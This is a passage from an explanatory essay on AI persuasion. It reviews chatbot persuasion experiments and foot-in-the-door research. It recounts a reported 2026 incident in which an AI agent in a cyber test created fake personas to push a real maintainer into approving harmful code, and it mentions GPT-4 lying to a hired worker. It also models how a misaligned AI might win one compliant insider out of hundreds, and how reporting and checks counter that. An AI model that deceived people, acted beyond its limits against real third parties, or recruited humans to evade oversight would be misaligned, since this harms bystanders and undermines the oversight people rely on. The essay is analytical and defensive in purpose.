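| **Switched sides on a policy** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
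| **Agreed to sign a petition** | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| **Donated to a campaign group** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Switched to the promoted supplement** | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Paid for a trial of a supplement** | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the chatbots did best in finance and worst in health. In every domain, they changed people's stated preferences more easily than what people did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.

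Akbulut and colleagues warn that the cards may explain part of the ranking. The health cards contained reviews, supposedly from a focus group, and changed more minds than the cards in other domains, which made the health chatbot look less persuasive by comparison. If we ignore the cards, the manipulative chatbot got more people to switch supplements than to switch sides on a policy. However, nobody knows how many people would have switched without reading or discussing anything, so the raw percentages don't give a reliable ranking either.

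The health chatbot does seem to have had problems, since participants found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than the others. The researchers suspect the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The comparison between investments and policy questions changes both the topic and the strength of people's attitudes, so it doesn't show that people's investments are easier to influence than their politics. The researchers invented the funds, so participants could not have had a view of them before the experiment. They read a few lines about a steady fund and a riskier one, then divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two. The policy questions were real, and some participants had probably thought about them before. The comparison between a snack and a party loyalty in the first section has the same problem.

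The supplements were invented too, yet the chatbots did much worse with them than with the funds. So a lack of prior views can't fully explain the finance result. People may have had stronger feelings about side effects than about investment risk, or the differences in the cards and the chatbots may have been enough to explain the gap.

Investing the bonus didn't require much confidence in the fund. Participants could keep the extra dollar or stake it on their chosen investments. They believed they would get $2 back if the investments grew by more than 5%, 50 cents if they fell by more than 5%, and $1 otherwise. On average, they would at least break even if growth was at least half as likely as a fall. More than half of the people who only read the cards chose to invest.

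The petition was also less demanding than those in the British experiments, because people only had to say they were willing to sign anonymously. Each person was shown a petition that matched their opinion at the end, and the researchers counted only signatures for the side they had promoted. Opponents therefore had to change sides before their signatures counted, so this result includes persuasion as well as mobilisation.

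In the policy experiments, the chatbot had similar effects whether or not it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. This is surprising because about 30% of its replies contained such tactics with the instructions, compared with 9% without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. They may have put people off, or the chatbot may have resorted to them with people who were already resisting.

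In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to sign, donate or make similar commitments, but their existing views were less likely to become stronger. These figures include people who read the cards, so they don't show that AI has a special effect in India. They are, however, another reason not to infer what people will do from how much their opinions change.

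### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

The acts in these experiments required at most a few minutes or a few pounds. Nobody tried to get participants to change how they vote, give up a weekend or hand over their savings. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the effects extend to higher-stakes behaviour.

A persuader might start with a small request, hoping that people who agree to it will later agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and the classic demonstration is *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966). In the first experiment, the researchers asked people a few questions about household soap, then later asked to send a team into their homes to list everything they used. More than half agreed, compared with about one in five of those who received only the large request.

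In the second experiment, a different person made each request. According to Doliński (2006), some people first signed a petition about road safety or keeping California clean, while others put a small sticker in their window. Both groups were then more willing to have a large, ugly billboard in front of their home telling people to drive carefully.

A post on the teaching site Macmillan Learning points out that the billboard results included everyone who had received the small request, whether or not they had agreed to it. This is sensible, because people who agree to one request are probably more helpful than average, so looking only at them would exaggerate the effect. But it also means the effect may not have come from agreeing to the small request.

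The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they do. Someone who signs a petition may start to see herself as a person who supports good causes, in which case the change in belief would follow the act. Doliński (2009) reports results that he considers a serious challenge to this explanation. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes are at work, including a wish to be consistent and a tendency to resist pressure, so a second request can make people less cooperative.

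The effect is also smaller than the original experiments suggest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, this would mean that about 58% of those who had received a small request first agreed, compared with 42% of the others. A difference that size could be very useful to a charity, but the technique works only for requests that help other people, and it depends on whether the first request comes with a reward. A company trying to sell a more expensive fund may not benefit.

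More recent evidence is even less encouraging. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes an attempt to repeat the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it worked in neither. No other study has found an effect as large as the original one.

The timing of the second request may matter too. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the second request, either immediately or two days later. The technique worked except when the same person asked again immediately. People were then less likely to agree than if they had received only the large request. If this applies to chatbots, one that gets a signature and immediately asks for something bigger could do worse than one that starts with the bigger request.

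We can make a rough estimate of what an AI system might gain from the technique. Suppose it talks to 100 people and gets 20 more of them to sign a petition than would have signed anyway. If signing makes each of them 17 percentage points more likely to agree to something larger, the gain is:

20 × 0.17 = 3.4 people

This assumes that the technique works as well as it does under the best conditions, so the real number is probably lower. It also counts only agreement, and people don't always do what they agree to do. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* covers the reverse technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for less. That technique had a correlation of 0.14 with saying yes, but only 0.08 with doing what was asked.

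The petition experiments tested a version of escalation within a single conversation. One of the eight strategies led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit promise, though the final request was only for a signature. This strategy increased signing by 20.6 percentage points, slightly more than the average of 19.7 for all eight.

The donation experiment gives a hint about whether giving once makes people more generous later. If it does, those who had talked to Claude should have given more of their second pound, because more of them had given before. The researchers found no sign of this, but their test could easily have missed it, because Claude had produced only about 6 more donors per 100 people than the canvassers had. Even if each of those extra donors had given 17 pence more the second time, the average would have risen by only about a penny. A better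 test would be to go back to people who had signed a petition and ask them to do something that takes real effort, such as spending a Saturday collecting signatures.

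## The software maintainer who refused: what a misaligned AI would need people to do

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a stranger to approve harmful code. The stranger maintained a small open-source program, deciding which proposed changes went into software that anyone can download and modify. The agent was taking a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and the maintainer had no connection with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agent invented several people to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

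A bystander had helped, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the harmful code while looking for projects to put on his CV, and posted a public warning. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, replied that he was wrong. Demir says the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked his suspicion with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which also made Mythos 5, the model running the agent, and he stood by his warning. The program's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons".

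The agent needed a single routine approval, so it only had to convince the maintainer that the code was harmless. It didn't have to change the maintainer's politics, values or loyalties. In the elaboration likelihood model, a second user who vouches for the code is a peripheral cue, which might be enough to persuade a maintainer who doesn't plan to read the code closely. Demir's warning gave the maintainer a reason to examine the code itself, and the agent had no good argument for the code on its merits.

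One refusal is little evidence of how other maintainers would respond. If they approved 95% of such changes, they would still refuse one in 20. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Human attackers have done better by being more patient. In 2024, a software engineer discovered that someone had hidden a way for intruders to get into computers running xz Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. The culprit had contributed useful work for about two years and become one of the program's maintainers. The engineer investigated only because logging in had become about half a second slower.

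### Whether the agent was misaligned

AISI gave the agent its overall goal of solving the challenge, but nobody asked it to deceive strangers. In a follow-up investigation, AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it is given. By that definition the agent was misaligned, though the incident is not evidence that it had long-term aims of its own.

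Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The test conditions partly explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that there was no permitted way to solve the challenge. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

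The agent may have treated the maintainer as part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

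AISI calls this motivated reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model never wrongly concluded that its targets were real, so its mistakes all went in one direction. Partisans who look for flaws only in unwelcome evidence show a similar pattern, although the causes may differ.

Models seem to differ in how readily they behave this way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to that point, so it overstates how often the model would attack from a fresh start. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, but less prominently than in Mythos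 5.

### Acts sorted by how much belief they require

An AI system with unintended goals might need people's help with many things, such as getting access to a computer or avoiding an inspection. The table lists seven things it might want a person to do, roughly in order of how much the person would have to believe.

| Act | What the person has to believe | Nearest case | How near |
|---|---|---|---|
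| **Routine approval** | This request is in order | The maintainer, the fund investors | Very near, but the maintainer is one case |
| **Paid errand** | The job is harmless and the pay is fair | Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN | Fairly near |
| **Money or access** | The recipient is genuine and deserves it | Donations to Save the Children | Near for small sums |
| **Inaction** | Nothing here needs attention | Defaults, the student's doubts | Fairly near |
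| **Advice to an official** | The advice is sound | The book buyers, the fund investors | Near for unfamiliar topics |
| **Loyalty that breaks rules** | The AI matters more than the rules | People attached to LaMDA and GPT-4o | Near for the attachment, less so for the act |
| **Mass political support** | The AI's side should have power | Chatbots arguing about candidates | Distant |

The order is a poor guide to how much damage each act could do. One approval can affect everyone who installs a program, so security experts worry about supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches its users. By comparison, a few thousand changed votes usually don't change who governs.

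The fund experiment shows how easily a chatbot can mislead people who have little reason to check. The investors' mistakes cost them pennies, and nobody reviewed their choices. An office worker approving the fortieth expense claim of the day may also have little reason to check. A maintainer responsible for software on other people's computers has more reason to be careful.

Paid errands require even less persuasion. The Fox News viewers watched CNN for the money and generally stopped when the payments ended. But they knew that researchers were paying them, and the job was plainly legal. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a closer case. In a safety test, a worker on an odd-jobs website was asked to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether the customer was a robot, and solved the puzzle after GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers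 carried out some of the steps for the model, so the test is better evidence about the worker than about how independently GPT-4 could act.

In the donation experiment, a chatbot got people to give away more of a £1 bonus, but the charity was real and most people can afford to lose a pound. Ordinary fraud is better evidence about large sums, since some people send their savings to strangers they have met only online. Unlike someone who gives away money, a person who hands over a password loses nothing immediately, but they may be breaking an employer's rules and could lose their job.

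An AI system may also benefit when people do nothing. In the experiments on defaults, people often kept whatever option they got by doing nothing. Most of them had no duty to look into the alternatives, as an inspector or auditor would have. Demir had no such duty either, but his case is closer to an inspector's. If the two accounts had convinced him to withdraw his warning, the maintainer might have approved the change without looking again.

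The evidence on advice to officials is mixed. Readers in the book experiment relied on a chatbot to describe unfamiliar titles, and an official who asks an assistant to compare six suppliers could be just as reliant on its descriptions. However, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's views of an economic policy, perhaps because the subject seldom came up. An official would raise the subject directly, so the book experiment may better predict how officials respond to advice about an obscure regulation. But on a question that has divided the parties for years, the official already has a view and probably has colleagues who disagree with it.

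Mass political support would require the most persuasion. The chatbots in the political experiments moved people by a few points, most of the effect faded, and few participants had to give up a loyalty. A misaligned AI that needed millions of converts would face the same difficulties as any campaign, so it would probably look for a plan that needed fewer people.

### Whether a few people are enough

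Two essays written before ChatGPT's release treated AI persuasion as a danger in its own right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, asked in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) whether something like an AI takeover could happen without any AI that was generally intelligent or had its own aims. He imagined people using AI tools to persuade one another until societies could no longer reason well about anything important. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasive AI might pose risks somewhat distinct from those of a power-seeking AI.

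Both were largely concerned with persuasion much more powerful than anything in the experiments so far. But if small acts by a few people can do serious damage, even weak persuasion might be dangerous. Suppose an AI system asks 300 people for the same thing, and each complies with probability 1%:

Chance that nobody complies: 0.99^300 = 4.9%

Chance that at least one person complies: 100% − 4.9% = 95.1%

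A campaign that persuaded 1% of voters would normally lose, but an AI system that needed one person to hand over a password would probably succeed even if 99% of people refused.

This calculation leaves out the people who raise the alarm. Suppose the system approaches people one at a time. Each person complies with probability 1%, reports the attempt with probability 5%, and otherwise ignores it. If a single report is enough to end the attempt, the chance that someone complies first is:

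0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

So the attempt fails five times out of six, on average after about 17 approaches, and the system almost never gets near its three-hundredth person. The chance of failure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would be the same if one person in 1,000 complied and five in 1,000 reported. Doubling the reporting rate helps exactly as much as halving the compliance rate, and it may well be easier, because an employer can make it simple to report a strange request but can't easily make every employee immune to one.

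Both calculations assume that each person's response is independent of the others'. That assumption may be badly wrong, because the same security training may protect all 300 people, or the same message may fool many of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has found an approach that works on one person in ten, and that otherwise its approach works on nobody. Each person still has a 1% chance of complying, but the chance that at least one of the 300 complies falls from 95% to about 10%. If the approach does work, though, about 30 people comply, compared with an average of three when everyone responds independently.

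The second calculation also assumes that reports arrive in time and that someone acts on them. If all 300 people received the request at once, about 15 would report it, but there would still be a 95% chance that at least one person complied. The reports would then help only if someone could undo the damage. A maintainer can withdraw a bad update before many people install it, but nobody can make a leaked secret private again. The people approached may also differ from the average. If a system could pick out people with a 5% chance of complying and a 1% chance of reporting, it would succeed five times out of six.

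The main counterargument is that 1% is far too high for acts that matter. Banks don't let a trainee transfer millions because of one email. People who can make consequential decisions usually know how much those decisions matter, have to answer for them, and work with others who check them. In the razor study, even the prospect of a free razor made students less receptive to weak arguments. Someone whose job depends on a decision should be even more careful.

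Checks help a lot if they are independent. Suppose an act needs approval from two people, each with a 1% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Even after trying 300 such pairs, a misaligned AI would have only about a 3% chance of success. But a second reviewer who assumes the first one checked carefully adds very little protection.

Having to answer for a decision doesn't always make people think harder about it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for ways to defend it. An official who has followed an assistant's advice for a year may therefore be a poor judge of whether that advice was sound.

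Some consequential decisions also look minor. The maintainer of a small network program probably doesn't feel like someone guarding critical infrastructure, and often works alone and unpaid. NDTV mentions the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian spies got into American government networks by tampering with software the government used. The argument about careful, accountable people is convincing for acts that everyone recognises as dangerous, but it is weaker for the first few rows of the table, where the AI system would benefit from choosing acts that seem too dull to check.

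### Loyalty without a persuasive message

Active loyalty differs from routine approval because the person must know roughly what they are doing and make a sacrifice. The best-known example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In late 2021, he began testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, to see whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. Over months of conversations, he came to believe that it was a person with feelings and rights.

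Lemoine took his concerns to Google executives, who investigated and found the evidence unconvincing. He then tried to find LaMDA a lawyer, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee, and published a transcript in which the chatbot described a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and fired him the next month for violating its confidentiality rules.

This looks like a strong attitude by the definition in the first section, since he kept it despite his employer's objections and acted on it even though doing so harmed him considerably. Yet nobody had set out to persuade him, and no single message seems to have convinced him. *The Washington Post* reported that LaMDA changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but his wider belief grew over many conversations that he chose to have. His own outlook also mattered, as Lemoine, who was also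 a priest, said he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA on religious rather than scientific grounds.

Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One person in several hundred is close to the rate in the first calculation, and although that is low for ordinary purposes, it could be enough for an AI system that needs only one ally inside a company. But Lemoine's loyalty achieved little for LaMDA. He could not change how Google treated the chatbot, his colleagues examined and rejected his claims, and he lost his access when Google dismissed him.

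A much larger group became attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its warm and often flattering manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI retired it anyway.

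These users broke no rules and were asking for something they wanted for themselves. People can be strongly devoted to a product without that devotion being dangerous. Americans protested in the same way when Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985. The company brought the old recipe back after 79 days, and nobody concluded that the drink had manipulated its customers.

Attachment to GPT-4o may still lead people to do more than devotion to a drink would, because a chatbot can respond to affection and make requests. Someone who regards it as a close friend might do what it asks for the same reasons people help their friends. The LaMDA and GPT-4o cases don't test this, because there is no sign that either model was trying to use its supporters for anything.

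We also don't know whether attachment to a chatbot gives it influence over unrelated beliefs. Kalla's experiment can't answer this, because few participants are likely to have thought of the chatbot as a friend. For a better test, researchers could recruit people who have used the same AI companion for a year, then compare their responses to the same request from that companion and from an unfamiliar chatbot. If people were more willing to sign a petition when their companion asked, the attachment could be acting as a cue, like a likeable endorser. It would be more worrying if they were more willing to break an employer's rules, but researchers could hardly test that with real rules.

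### How developers and officials define the danger

AI companies have had to decide how persuasive a model must be before they treat it as a severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting dangerous capabilities. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviours in high-stakes contexts.

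The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April and keeps the threshold but describes it in more detail. A model reaches it if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations Google has identified as high-stakes, and if this is likely to cause harm on a severe scale beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially as research develops.

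The maintainer incident doesn't fit this definition easily. Google lists manipulation under misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, but nobody had told the agent to deceive the maintainer. And an AI system that obtains one approval hasn't changed beliefs systematically or substantially, even if the consequences are severe. Google's framework covers misalignment separately, and the relevant threshold is whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. That might include deceiving a human reviewer, but the threshold doesn't mention persuasion.

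Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation threshold, reasoning that harm from manipulation tends to develop slowly and that society can defend itself. This seems right for attempts to change public opinion, which take time and attract attention, but a harmful approval can take effect within minutes. The student and the maintainer are a good example of a social defence that worked, but it depended on the student happening to look at the right program, which makes Google's argument less reassuring.

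Google DeepMind (2026) measures a model's propensity to manipulate, or how often it attempts manipulation, separately from its efficacy, or how well the manipulation works. Propensity is closer to what went wrong in AISI's test, where the agent's attempts at manipulation failed but it made them without being instructed to. A safety test that measured only efficacy might have missed the problem. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google largely decides for itself whether to act on such results, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

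OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the first version, published in December 2023, a model would have reached the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

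There is a reasonable case for that decision, since no model in the experiments comes close to convincing nearly everyone to act against their interests, and rules about political campaigning address misuse that OpenAI can observe. But neither the old threshold nor the new rules cover a model that persuades one person in a hundred to do something small. By the arithmetic above, that can be enough if nobody reports the attempt in time.

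The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared with the support of about 30 governments, also lists manipulation among the risks of malicious use. It concludes that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The report appeared nearly six months before AISI's incident, and its evidence comes mainly from people using AI to influence other people, so it contains little evidence about AI agents that try to persuade people without being asked.
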